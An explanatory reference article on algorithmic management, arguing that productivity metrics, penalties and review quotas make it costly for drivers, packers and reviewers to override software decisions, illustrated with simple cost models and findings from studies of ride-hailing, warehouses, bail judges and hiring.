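# How productivity metrics weaken the human override in algorithmic management

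## Algorithmic management and the people who can overrule it

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, time, monitor and score work and to discipline workers, wholly or partly replacing managers in these tasks. It developed on ride-hailing platforms and has since spread to warehouses, shops, hospitals and offices. People can usually still override the software, either by ignoring an instruction as a worker or by cancelling a decision as a manager or reviewer.

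In *Between the Algorithm and a Hard Place*, Enriquez (2023) describes the dilemma of a driver who carries passengers for Uber and delivers parcels for Amazon Flex, Amazon's app-based delivery programme. The app's route runs along a street the driver knows to be hazardous, and the app tracks how closely the car keeps to that route. Other drivers have said that straying too far brings a warning and a strike, and that too many strikes end the job. The driver can take another road and keep the car intact, then receive an automated email a few days later about a lowered score. Or the driver can follow the route, damage the car, and pay a repair bill larger than the trip's earnings. Enriquez adds that there is often no human manager above the software for the driver to appeal to.

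The scenario is an illustration based on interviews with workers, not a report of a single incident, and the strike in it is hearsay among drivers. That makes little difference to the driver's choice, because a driver who expects a strike for leaving the bad road has the same reason to stay on it whether or not the company would ever issue one.

### From instruction to consequence

*Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015), a study of Uber and its rival Lyft, introduced the term "algorithmic management". The researchers interviewed 21 drivers in 13 American cities and checked their accounts against interviews with 12 passengers, 128 posts on driver forums, and 132 official posts and documents from the two companies. Nineteen of the drivers worked part time, and none had done the work for more than a year. Such a sample helps explain how the system worked, but it is a poor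 basis for estimating how often anything happened.

Their definition covers software that takes on managerial functions, plus the "surrounding institutional devices" that support it. The second half is easy to skip over, but it does a lot of work. An app that suggests a route is just navigation. It becomes management when the company attaches something to leaving the route. On Uber and Lyft, as Lee and colleagues describe them, the attachment worked in four steps:

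1. The software issued an instruction. By Uber's account, a ride request went to the closest driver, who had 15 seconds to accept it.
2. The app tracked the response. There was no way to decline actively, so a driver who did not want the ride had to let the time run out. After each ride the passenger rated the driver out of five.
3. The software turned the record into scores: an average passenger rating, and an acceptance rate.
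4. The company attached consequences to the scores. A high acceptance rate could qualify a driver for guaranteed hourly pay during promotions. A low rate or a low rating could bring a review or immediate deactivation, which means the suspension or closure of the account and so the end of access to the work.

Then the next request arrived, and the driver answered it knowing about step 4.

The reason for a refusal is lost between the second step and the third. Suppose a driver receives 50 requests and accepts 45, an acceptance rate of 90%. One more refusal would lower the rate to 88%, whether the driver was tired of short trips or afraid of the passenger. Lee and colleagues found women who would not pick up men without profile pictures at night, drivers who avoided passengers whom others had reported on the forums for misbehaving, and glitches that displayed a request with only a few seconds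 left to answer. Requests missed or declined for these reasons all counted as ordinary refusals. Drivers sometimes emailed the company to explain, but often got no reply.

The researchers in the same study, however, saw no serious problems arise from this inflexibility, and most drivers were satisfied with how much control they had over assignments. The pressure to accept also meant that more passengers got rides. Some drivers had learned to avoid unwanted requests without lowering their acceptance rates. One switched the app off and on at traffic lights because he had worked out that Lyft widened a driver's pick-up radius the longer the driver waited. Others parked between colleagues' cars when they wanted a break, so that requests would go elsewhere. The loop penalises departures that the software records, so a worker who understands the software well enough can sometimes depart without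 leaving a record. A driver who lacks that knowledge has to accept the ride or have a refusal recorded.

The scores at the third step are what the title of this reference means by productivity metrics: recorded measures of speed, volume, acceptance or punctuality on which pay, access to work or discipline depends. Firms tend to optimise for speed, throughput and cost because these are easy to measure, according to the Brussels think tank CEPS's *Algorithmic management isn’t the problem* (2025), which places the fault in that choice of target and regards the technology itself as neutral. Six metrics will come up repeatedly:

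- Acceptance rate: the requests a worker accepts, divided by all the requests the software sends to that worker.
- Cancellation rate: the share of accepted jobs that the worker then drops.
- On-time rate: the share of pick-ups, deliveries or shifts that the worker makes by the set time.
- Units per hour: the number of items a warehouse worker picks, packs or stows in an hour.
- Time off task: Amazon's name for time in a shift when the system records no scan or other tracked activity for a worker.
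- Cases per shift: the number of appeals or flagged decisions that a reviewer closes in a shift.

The last of these measures a person whose job is to check the software, so the loop can close around the checker as well.

### How far it has spread

Survey estimates of how common algorithmic management is range from 14.5% to 90%. Some of that variation reflects real differences between countries, but much of it comes from surveys counting different things.

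The high figure is from the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, a brief on its survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% of managers said that their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and the figure for Japan was 40%. The survey listed 15 kinds of tool, and a firm needed only one to count as an adopter, so a company that only logs working hours by computer counts the same as one that times every movement. The tools did not have to involve artificial intelligence, and many do not.

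The share of firms that use software to punish is more relevant to a worker who is thinking of ignoring an instruction. Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, reports from the same survey that 67% of American firms use software to sanction poor performance, compared with 4% in the four European countries and 1% in Japan. The gap is similar for software that tracks the speed of work, which 72% of American firms and 15% of European ones use. Stan reports that the OECD attributes the difference to regulation, but the OECD brief lists regulation as one possible reason firms avoid the harsher tools, alongside the attitudes of firms and workers and the dialogue between them. The fieldwork dates from summer 2024, so the shares may well be higher now.

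Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*, asked workers instead of managers, and asked a narrower question. Their survey, which the European Commission's research service ran in late 2024 and early 2025, reached 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries. On algorithmic management, it asked whether automatic systems, with little or no human input, sometimes did particular things that supervisors normally do. Separate questions covered digital monitoring. The main analysis leaves out the self-employed, and with them many platform workers, which makes it a fair measure of the spread into ordinary jobs. Sorted by the four steps of the loop, some of the answers look like this:

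| Step | What workers reported | Share of EU workers |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Software allocates their shifts or working time | 24% |
| Instruction | Software allocates their tasks | 21% |
| Instruction | They must follow automated directions | 10% |
| Instruction | Software sets their speed of work | 5% |
| Tracking | Digital systems record their working hours | 37% |
| Tracking | Digital systems track their vehicle | 8% |
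| Score | Software ranks them against colleagues | 12% |
| Consequence | Software awards points, prizes or stars | 13% |
| Consequence | Software can cancel their shifts after a low rating | 7% |

Software allocates hours to about a quarter of these workers, but only 7% (16% in Spain) say that it can take hours away over a poor rating. Many European employees therefore receive automated instructions without facing an automated penalty for departing from them, though a human boss with access to the same data may still penalize them.

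The heaviest combinations of monitoring and algorithmic management are rarer still. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), a short brief on the same survey, reports that 7% of workers have their physical location tracked digitally and their work directed by software, while 2% face every main type of monitoring and algorithmic management at once. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues find the 7% mostly in sectors such as mining, transport and logistics. Both groups report more stress and less autonomy, while the milder combinations show no significant harm. These are correlations, and transport jobs were already stressful before software began directing them.

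Other counts fall in between. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, cites one 2024 survey in which algorithmic management affected 42.3% of EU workers and another in which 14.5% of firms used it. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites a European Commission poll from October 2026 in which 42% of the small and medium-sized firms and mid-caps surveyed used either AI or algorithmic management, and 36% named performance monitoring among their current applications. Because the poll combined the two technologies in one question, it cannot show how much algorithmic management alone has grown since 2024.

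In the United States, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2024) found that around a third of working adults report automated management of their tasks or schedules. Workers under more intensive productivity monitoring also reported more pressure to work faster than they felt was healthy or safe. Being able to slow down against instructions matters most under this kind of pressure.

### Deviation and reversal

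In the case of the hazardous street, two people could have overridden the software. The driver could have left the route. This is deviation, the worker's form of override, which also includes declining a task, slowing down or changing the prescribed method. Someone at the company could have cancelled the warning afterwards. This is reversal, in which a manager or reviewer cancels or changes an automated decision about a worker or about staffing.

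The driver's ability to deviate and the reviewer's ability to reverse a penalty fail in different ways. The driver can see the road and has to decide on the spot, but has no power over the score that follows. The reviewer can change the score, but only days later, using a record that shows a car leaving a route and probably nothing about the state of the street. A reviewer also cannot undo the damage to a car whose driver stayed on the road. Still, a working system of reversal makes it easier for drivers to deviate, because they can trust that someone will read their explanation and cancel an unfair warning. The unanswered emails in the 2015 study suggest that early ride-hailing drivers had little of that reassurance.

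Managers play a larger part in conventional workplaces. Most current systems there assist managers without fully automating their decisions, according to EPRS, which adds that work often intensifies despite this oversight. Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic management in a work context* that organisations choose whether to act on an algorithm's recommendation. A company that lets a score trigger a dismissal automatically could have put a manager in between. They also argue that algorithmic management can strengthen management as a whole while weakening individual managers. If they are right, a supervisor with formal power to reverse a decision may have little room to use it.

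A firm that has to show human control over its software can point to either the worker or the manager. Pointing to the worker is simplest on platforms, where drivers are independent contractors who choose when and where to drive and can let any request lapse, so the firm might argue that nobody forced them to drive where they did. Pointing to the manager has more official backing. Briône's policy paper for Acas, the British workplace conciliation service, recommends that a human manager should always have final responsibility for workplace decisions. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by the start of December 2026, includes access to human review of significant decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The EU's AI Act separately requires human oversight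 of certain high-risk employment systems.

There are decent reasons to want a person who can overrule the software, and 60% of managers in the OECD survey said the software improved their decisions. But among managers who use these tools, the problem they named most often was unclear accountability after a wrong decision (28%), and 27% said they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations. Naming a responsible person evidently does not guarantee that the person knows which decisions to reverse, or who is accountable if they don't.

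Even a reviewer who understands the decision perfectly has a job to keep, and so does the driver. The rules may let the driver leave the route and the reviewer cancel the warning, but doing so may hurt their score, earnings, future work or standing with their own boss, possibly enough to deter them even when the software is wrong.

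## What an override costs the person who makes it

An override is usable if the person who has to make it expects to gain more from it personally than they lose. Expectations matter because people decide before they know how things will turn out. The losses include time, pay, a worse score and any added risk of losing the work. The gains include money, safety and the value the person places on getting a decision right, so a conscientious reviewer may have a usable override where a colleague in the same position does not.

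An override can be usable under this definition even if it is wrong. A driver who ignores the app's route to pad a fare has a usable override if nobody checks. Whether a firm should want overrides to have few consequences for the workers who make them is a separate question.

An override can also work but be too risky to use. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, from real but unattractive options, such as halting a production line for fun. Halting the line for a good reason is similarly unattractive to a worker who expects to be fired for it, even if the stop button works.

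Sterz and colleagues argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. They treat the personal consequences of an override mainly as something that can undermine those intentions, not as a separate condition. For example, people who must file a report after every override may leave an output alone because they could not easily justify changing it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the same four conditions, likewise treats willingness to do the job as a matter of sustained motivation.

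Other papers treat the risk to the person who overrides as a question of authority. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) discusses operators who do not override because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right, and attributes this to a lack of perceived agency. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) comes closest to describing an override that people can actually use, because it counts people as having authority only if overriding "carries no career cost under a throughput metric".

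A reviewer can have full power to reverse a decision and every intention of doing the job well, and still not have time to do so while meeting productivity targets. An employer who blames poor motivation will send the reviewer on a course, and one who blames weak authority will rewrite the job description, but neither response makes a reversal any quicker.

### Four other reasons for leaving the software alone

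Suppose an employer promised that nobody would lose anything by overriding the software, the staff believed it, and nothing else changed. If the staff then overrode it more often, the prospect of losing something had been holding them back. The promise would make little difference in any of the following cases.

Lack of authority is the easiest obstacle to recognise. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Its members could have objected at no risk to themselves, but their objections would not have changed the grades.

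A person may instead lack the information needed to override a system. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automated system called MCAS sometimes pushed the aircraft's nose down unexpectedly. The EDPS attributes the pilots' difficulty in overriding it to limited transparency and inadequate training, and links these failures to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. The pilots' own lives were at stake, so a promise of leniency would not have helped.

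Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated output too much. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among experienced radiologists as well as novices. One way to distinguish this bias from fear of the consequences of an override is to ask the person, privately and with nothing at stake, whether the software got the case right. A biased person will tend to say yes, while someone who went along with the software to avoid those consequences will say no.

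A dispatcher who has let software plan every delivery route for five years may lose the skill needed to override it. If a flood closes half the roads and the software keeps sending vans towards the water, the dispatcher can see the mistake and is free to replan, but may no longer know the back roads. The 2026 paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that overseeing wears down the capacities that oversight needs. Removing the penalty for overriding would help the dispatcher only slowly, through practice.

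In practice, people often follow an algorithm both because they trust it and because they fear blame. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, introduced a tool called HART that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followthe tool's ratings. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias, and it may be. But an officer who released a suspect against a high rating would have had to justify that decision if the suspect reoffended, so we can't tell from the officers' behavior alone whether they trusted the tool or were protecting themselves.

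A tight quota can lead a reviewer to miss some errors and decline to correct others. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes automation bias as mainly a matter of misplaced attention and lists workload among its causes. Research has paid more attention to missed errors than to those a reviewer notices but doesn't correct. *How context matters* (2025), a study of welfare administration staff, observes that earlier work concentrated on the cognitive limitations of the people doing the oversight.

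### When a deviation pays

For a worker, a deviation is usable when

b > c + r × Δp × V

where:

- b is the worker's own gain from deviating;
- c is the cost of the time it takes;
- r is the chance that the company records the deviation and does not excuse it;
- Δp is the rise in the chance of deactivation that follows from one recorded, unexcused deviation;
- V is what the account is worth to the worker above the next best job.

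In an example with invented figures, a driver's app prescribes a hazardous street. Leaving the route spares the driver a 10% chance of a $400 repair, an expected saving of b = $40. The detour takes time worth $5. Without a penalty, the driver would leave the route, since $40 is far more than $5.

The driver also risks a penalty. There is an even chance that the company records the detour and does not excuse it (r = 0.5), and an unexcused detour raises the chance of deactivation by four percentage points (Δp = 0.04). The account pays $150 a week more than the next best job, and the driver expects to keep it for another 20 weeks, so V = $3,000. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.04 × $3,000 = $60, which brings the cost of the detour to $65. The driver stays on the bad street because the expected repair cost there is only $40. If the driver already has a strike, and another unexcused detour would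 raise the chance of deactivation by 12 points, the cost of the detour rises to $185.

In the first case, a detour has only a 2% chance of ending in deactivation, but on these figures the driver is still right not to take it. A company that seldom deactivates anyone for leaving a route can therefore still deter nearly everyone from doing it.

With the other figures unchanged, the detour becomes worthwhile once r falls below about 29%. An appeals process that reliably accepted good reasons would therefore make this override usable without changing the penalty. For the driver with a strike, r would have to fall below about 10%.

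V also matters, and it varies by driver. A driver who values the account at less than $1,750 because another job is almost as good would take the detour, but one who relies on the account for the rent would not. The drivers who depend most on the app are therefore the least free to override it, even though it gives everyone the same map and rules.

Workers also have to guess at r and Δp. Enriquez writes that most workers in similar automated conditions lose their jobs for failing to obey "optimized" instructions. The article gives no figures, and it is hard to know how far the claim extends beyond the workers interviewed. But a driver who believed it would estimate Δp at well above 0.04.

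The formula probably understates the cost for many workers. It treats a 2% chance of losing $3,000 as equal to a certain loss of $60, but a driver with no savings would pay more than $60 to avoid that risk. It also leaves out smaller penalties for deviating, such as a missed bonus or a lower rating from a passenger annoyed by the longer route. These would have to be added to the right-hand side along with c.

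### How many reversals fit into a shift

For a reviewer the cost comes mostly as time. Suppose the reviewer has m minutes per case on average, needs a minutes to confirm a decision and o minutes to reverse one. Reversal takes longer because the reviewer has to gather evidence, write reasons and perhaps contact someone. If the reviewer reverses a share x of the cases, the average time per case is (1 − x) × a + x × o, and this must not exceed m. The highest reversal rate that meets the target is therefore

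x = (m − a) / (o − a)

This example also uses invented figures. Confirming a decision takes 5 minutes, reversing one takes 25, and a shift lasts 480 minutes. The last column assumes that the software gets 30% of decisions wrong.

| Cases per shift | Minutes per case | Highest reversal rate | Reversals possible | Errors that must stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 35% | 14 | 0 of 12 |
| 60 | 8 | 15% | 9 | 9 of 18 |
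| 80 | 6 | 5% | 4 | 20 of 24 |
| 96 | 5 | 0% | 0 | all 29 |

A reversal takes 20 minutes longer than a confirmation, enough time to confirm four other cases. Raising the target by a third, from 60 cases a shift to 80, therefore cuts the number of reversals a reviewer has time for from nine to four. At 96 cases a shift, the reviewer has no time to reverse any decision, even though the law and the software still allow it.

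These are the best results the reviewer could achieve, and only if five minutes is long enough to recognise an error and the reviewer never uses a reversal on a correct decision. At 60 cases a shift, at least half the errors stand even if the reviewer is fully authorised, well informed, unbiased and skilled.

A reviewer who needs to override more cases than the ceiling allows can work unpaid after the shift, skim the cases that look fine, or miss the target. If skimming cuts confirmation to three minutes, the ceiling at 60 cases rises from 15% to about 23%, but more errors slip through in the skimmed cases. A reviewer who considers missing the target has to weigh, as the driver does, the value of getting the decision right against the expected damage to their record.

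Sterz and colleagues suggest that software could select the outputs that most need a person's attention, leaving considerably fewer to review. This would help if the firm lowered the reviewer's target accordingly. Otherwise, the reviewer would have the same few minutes for each output but find errors in a higher share of them, and would have to leave more of those errors uncorrected.

### Who measures it, who benefits and who takes the blame

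The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained why measuring one part of a job can damage the rest of it. In their model an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure some of them better than others. A simplified version has two tasks, speed and judgement. The worker puts effort s into speed and effort j into judgement, and the employer pays a rate p for measured speed and a rate q for measured judgement. Effort is tiring in proportion to nothing except its total, so the worker chooses s and j to maximise

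p × s + q × j − C(s + j)

where C is the cost of the total effort to the worker. An extra minute costs the same wherever it goes, so it goes to the task with the higher rate. If the employer cannot measure judgement at all, q is zero and any reward for speed draws effort away from judgement.

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that incentives for one task should get weaker as competing tasks get harder to measure. In some jobs the best contract is a fixed wage, even where good measures of output exist. A fixed wage works as long as people will do some work without a bonus, because it gives them no reason to favour the tasks that the employer measures. Their leading example is paying teachers by pupils' test scores, which may lead teachers to neglect curiosity and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. They also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her pupils the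 test answers in 1989.

Judgement about when to override is very hard to measure. It often prevents something, such as a crash on a bad street, and no scanner records a crash that did not happen. A reviewer's job is especially awkward because confirmations, which anyone can count, compete with reversals, whose value is hard to establish. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend grouping tasks by how easily an employer can measure them, so that one person does the countable work and another does the rest. A firm could assign routine confirmations and disputed cases to different reviewers. It could not divide a driver's work this way, because a driver has to judge the road while driving on it.

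Quotas and strikes take effect at a threshold, unlike the smooth rates of pay in the model. A picker far above the required rate can stop to deal with a problem and stay above it, while one just above it risks falling short. So the pressure against using judgement should be strongest for people near the threshold.

Even if a firm could measure good overrides perfectly, it would face another problem, because much of the benefit goes to someone other than the worker. Suppose a reviewer finds that the software wrongly deactivated a driver whose account was worth $3,000, and reversing the decision takes 20 extra minutes. The time is well spent, but the driver receives the benefit while the reviewer ends the shift with a worse count. Similarly, a courier who slows down outside a school, against the schedule, protects the children but is the only one marked late. In the worker's inequality, b includes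 the benefit to others only to the extent that the worker cares about them.

Blame makes this worse if people judge a mistake more harshly when it went against advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this with a judge who must either detain a defendant or release them on bail. Detaining someone who would have behaved well causes a loss of k. Releasing someone who then offends or fails to appear causes a loss of n. Having weighed all the evidence, including the algorithm's recommendation, the judge should release anyone whose chance of misconduct is no higher than

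k / (k + n)

McLaughlin and Spiess then add a personal loss, d, which the judge suffers only after releasing someone against a recommendation to detain and turning out to be wrong. When the algorithm recommends detention, the cut-off falls to

k / (k + n + d)

Say that k = 1, n = 4 and d = 5. The cut-off falls from 20% to 10%. A defendant whose risk the judge puts at 15% stays in jail, although the judge believes that release is the better decision. Information from the courtroom that was unavailable to the algorithm has no effect on the outcome. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that d might come from audits and public backlash, but also from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more keenly than equal gains. An employer can change how it audits reviewers, but it has less control over their fear of being the one who overruled the algorithm.

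Field evidence shows that recommendations affect decisions in roughly this way. Bail judges in Kentucky already had access to an algorithm's risk levels when, in June 2011, the state began to recommend against money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared these defendants with high-risk ones, who received no such recommendation, before and after the change. Lenient decisions rose by about 50%. Some of the rise may have come from a new duty to consider the risk levels, which judges had previously used in about 80% of cases by Albright's estimate. Allowing for this, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

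Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it. The result fits that explanation well, since the judges received little new information about the defendants. Other explanations are possible, such as that judges took the recommendation as a statement of what the state wanted.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) measured blame more directly. Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on the dose of chemotherapy, then rated on a seven-point scale whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision. The final samples were 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, all three groups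 rated the doctor who accepted the advice as more reasonable than the one who rejected it. The American averages were 5.45 for accepting and 4.74 for rejecting. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, the ratings for accepting and rejecting were about equal.

Comparing doctors who gave the same treatment helps separate the effect of overriding the AI from a preference for standard care, since a doctor who rejects advice to give the standard dose also ends up giving an unusual one. Americans rated a doctor who gave the unusual dose on the AI's advice at 5.16, and one who gave it against the AI's advice at 4.74. The gap was wider among German physicians, at about three-quarters of a point, and almost absent among German laypeople. Following the software therefore seems to offer some protection, though the difference is under one point on a seven-point scale and does not appear in every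 group. Judges and doctors also have more standing than most warehouse supervisors, and nobody in these studies had a quota to meet.

People who have to answer for their decisions can still make good ones. Sterz and colleagues expect a sense of accountability to make people more attentive as well as more nervous. Accountability does harm when only one kind of decision needs an explanation. If a reviewer has to write a report for each reversal but not for a confirmation, confirming is the safer choice whenever the case is unclear.

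### Why a firm might want deviation to cost something

One argument for penalizing drivers who leave the route is that some do so for their own benefit. Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi (2021), in *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?*, matched Uber trips with taxi trips that had the same optimal route. Taxi drivers detoured by about 7% on airport routes, and by more when the passenger was not local and so was less likely to notice. Uber drivers were more likely to detour on airport routes when surge pricing, the higher fare at busy times, was high. If a platform did not penalize drivers for leaving the route, passengers would pay for these detours.

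People who override in good faith may also be wrong. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A firm that expects similar results from its supervisors has a legitimate reason to discourage overrides.

Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that restrictions can replace incentives, and that employers should rely on them most where performance is hard to measure. A platform that cannot tell a safety detour from a detour that pads the fare may find it simplest to discourage both. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also gives a reason to put more pressure on drivers who own their cars. These drivers pay for wear and repairs themselves, so they may be more cautious with the car than the customer would like, and stronger rewards for output offset this.

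These arguments justify charging the driver something for a detour, but not just any amount. A detour delays the passenger and perhaps the next passenger too. If the delay costs them $8 in total, a charge of $8 would make the driver take their interests into account. The driver on the hazardous street would then compare a gain of $40 with a cost of $13 and leave the route, which is the right result for everyone involved. The expected penalty of $60 in the earlier example deters every detour worth less than $65 to the driver, including detours that careful drivers would take to avoid potholes as well as those meant to pad the fare.

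A platform can collect drivers' reasons for detours and have somebody read them, which costs the firm money and lowers r for drivers with a good excuse. A platform that chooses not to do this has to set one penalty for good and bad detours alike, because its records do not contain the reason.

### What a low override rate can hide

A low override rate sometimes means that the software is usually right and seldom needs correcting, but the rate alone cannot confirm this. For example, two firms might each use software that makes 1,000 decisions. At the first firm, 50 decisions are wrong and the reviewers reverse all of them. At the second, 300 are wrong, but the reviewers have to close 80 cases a shift and can reverse only 5% of decisions, or 50. Both firms report an override rate of 5%, although the first has no errors left and the second has at least 250.

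Workers' deviations are even harder to count. The ride-hailing drivers who learned to avoid requests without lowering their acceptance rates were recorded as complying. A low recorded rate of deviation might therefore mean that the instructions are good, that workers fear the penalties, or that they have become skilled at hiding their deviations.

It is more useful to compare the share of wrong decisions that people override with the share of right ones. Calculating this requires knowing which decisions were wrong. A technical fault made that possible in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a child-welfare hotline uses a risk score from 1 to 20 to help staff decide which calls to investigate. After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, the fault fed wrong inputs into some of the scores, which the county disclosed. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova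 (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even for the highest-risk cases, where they needed a supervisor's approval to drop the call.

This is encouraging evidence that some obstacles don't stop people from overriding. Most of the wrong scores were only slightly off, so the staff were catching more than absurd errors. Still, needing approval is a different sort of burden from missing a quota. Approval takes some time, but it also means a supervisor shares the responsibility if the decision goes badly, which may make the override easier to live with.

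Few employers will have a fault that is this useful for research. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision can rarely prove automation bias, and that for many decisions nobody can say what the unbiased result would have been. In a hiring example they borrow, software selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% fairness standard set by the software's maker, but the employer may still judge the process to have been fair. Disputes over whether a driver deserved deactivation can be just as hard to settle.

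A firm can test whether its quota discourages reversals by changing the quota, leaving the software alone, and comparing the reversal rates in its records. If the rate climbs from 5% to 15% when the quota drops from 80 cases a shift to 60, and the mix of cases is unchanged, the old rate reflected the quota and not the quality of the software. The firm would then have to recheck a sample of the extra reversals, without a quota, to find out how many were right.

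## When departing from the algorithm's instruction helps and when it hurts

A quota or penalty that discourages overrides does little harm if most overrides are mistakes. Researchers studying warehouses, courts, shops and delivery vans often find that people who override software do worse on average than the software would have done. In several of their studies, though, some overrides did better than the software, and a firm that suppressed all overrides would have lost those improvements.

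### Better information and awkward instructions

In the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, software tells packers which items to put in which box, and in what order, to fill each box as fully as possible. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that doing so slowed packing. The paper distinguishes information deviations, where the worker knows something the algorithm doesn't and has a better solution, from complexity deviations, where the worker can't carry out the instruction exactly or would rather not.

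*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) explains that the algorithm ignored whether items fold or squash, so a packer holding a soft coat could sometimes see that a smaller box would do. Choosing the smaller box for that reason is an information deviation. A packer who faces a pile of oddly shaped items and reaches for a larger box is more likely to be avoiding complexity. *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making* (Imdahl, 2023) reports that roughly three-quarters of the switches were to larger boxes and that packing time rose by about 50%. Some of that increase is probably because the packages that prompt a switch are often hard to pack anyway.

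Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict which packages would lead Alibaba's packers to take a larger box, and changed the algorithm to prescribe the larger box for those packages from the start, instead of telling packers to stop switching. Over two weeks in 2018, they randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm in a trial covering 757 workers and 782,360 packages. Among the targeted packages, the rate of switching to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020) reports an estimated saving of more than $2.6 million a year, with the time saved outweighing the cost of the extra cardboard.

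The complexity deviations are hard to dismiss as laziness, because packing got faster when the software prescribed the larger box at the outset. At least part of the delay therefore came from instructions to use boxes that were hard to pack. The trial had no group in which Alibaba punished switching, so it can't show what stricter enforcement would have done. But a firm that had penalised the packers would have had fewer recorded deviations to learn from.

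Extra effort also explains much of what happened when a Japanese vending-machine company tested an algorithm for choosing which drinks to stock. The algorithm raised revenue in simulations but not in the field experiment described in Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, because on average the workers who filled the machines ignored it. They had incentives to increase sales, but they gave the added workload as their main reason for not following the advice, according to the Hong Kong university HKUST. High performers ignored it more than others. When Kawaguchi fed the workers' own sales forecasts into the algorithm, they became somewhat more willing to follow it, especially the high performers.

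The appeal reviewer with 80 cases a shift has the opposite problem, because confirming the software's decision is quicker than reversing it. Time pressure pushes people towards whichever option is less work, which may be obeying the software or ignoring it, depending on the job. It doesn't make them particularly likely to override the software in the cases where it is wrong.

A correct instruction can also look wrong to the person who receives it. In an online game, players ran a virtual kitchen that had lost its chef, and an algorithm advised some of them to give a slow server two of the four cooking jobs. Only 24–48% followed this advice, whereas 83–88% of another group followed a more intuitive tip from earlier players. Yet 19% of those who saw the algorithm's tip found the best possible strategy by the final round, compared with fewer than 1% of everyone else. Lee and Sinchaisri, in *Exploring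 non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, read comments from 247 players who had received the algorithm's tip. Many found it counterintuitive or couldn't work out how to fit it into a plan, and some tried it once, did badly and gave up. One player disliked it because the rounds spent trying it had brought no bonus.

### The case for limiting overrides

Hiring provides some of the strongest evidence against discretion. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examines 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers saw whether each applicant fell into the top, middle or bottom group, but could still hire whomever they liked. According to NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, relying on the test raised new hires' average time in the job by about 15%. Given similar pools of applicants, managers who more often passed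 over higher scorers for lower ones ended up with hires who left sooner. If these managers had been spotting talent that the test missed, their hires should have stayed longer.

The managers' main duty was to fill vacancies, so some of their bad overrides may have come from pressure to fill posts quickly. A manager with an empty shift on Monday might take a middling applicant who can start at once over a better one who can't. If this happened often, a firm could reduce bad overrides either by easing that pressure or by taking away the managers' discretion.

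Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of bail judges underperformed the algorithm when they overrode it, and that these judges mostly made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. In a field experiment cited by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, merchants at a car parts retailer overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time and reduced profitability by nearly 6%. The merchants improved profits on products whose sales were growing, perhaps because the tool had little sales history to work from, but lost money on products in decline.

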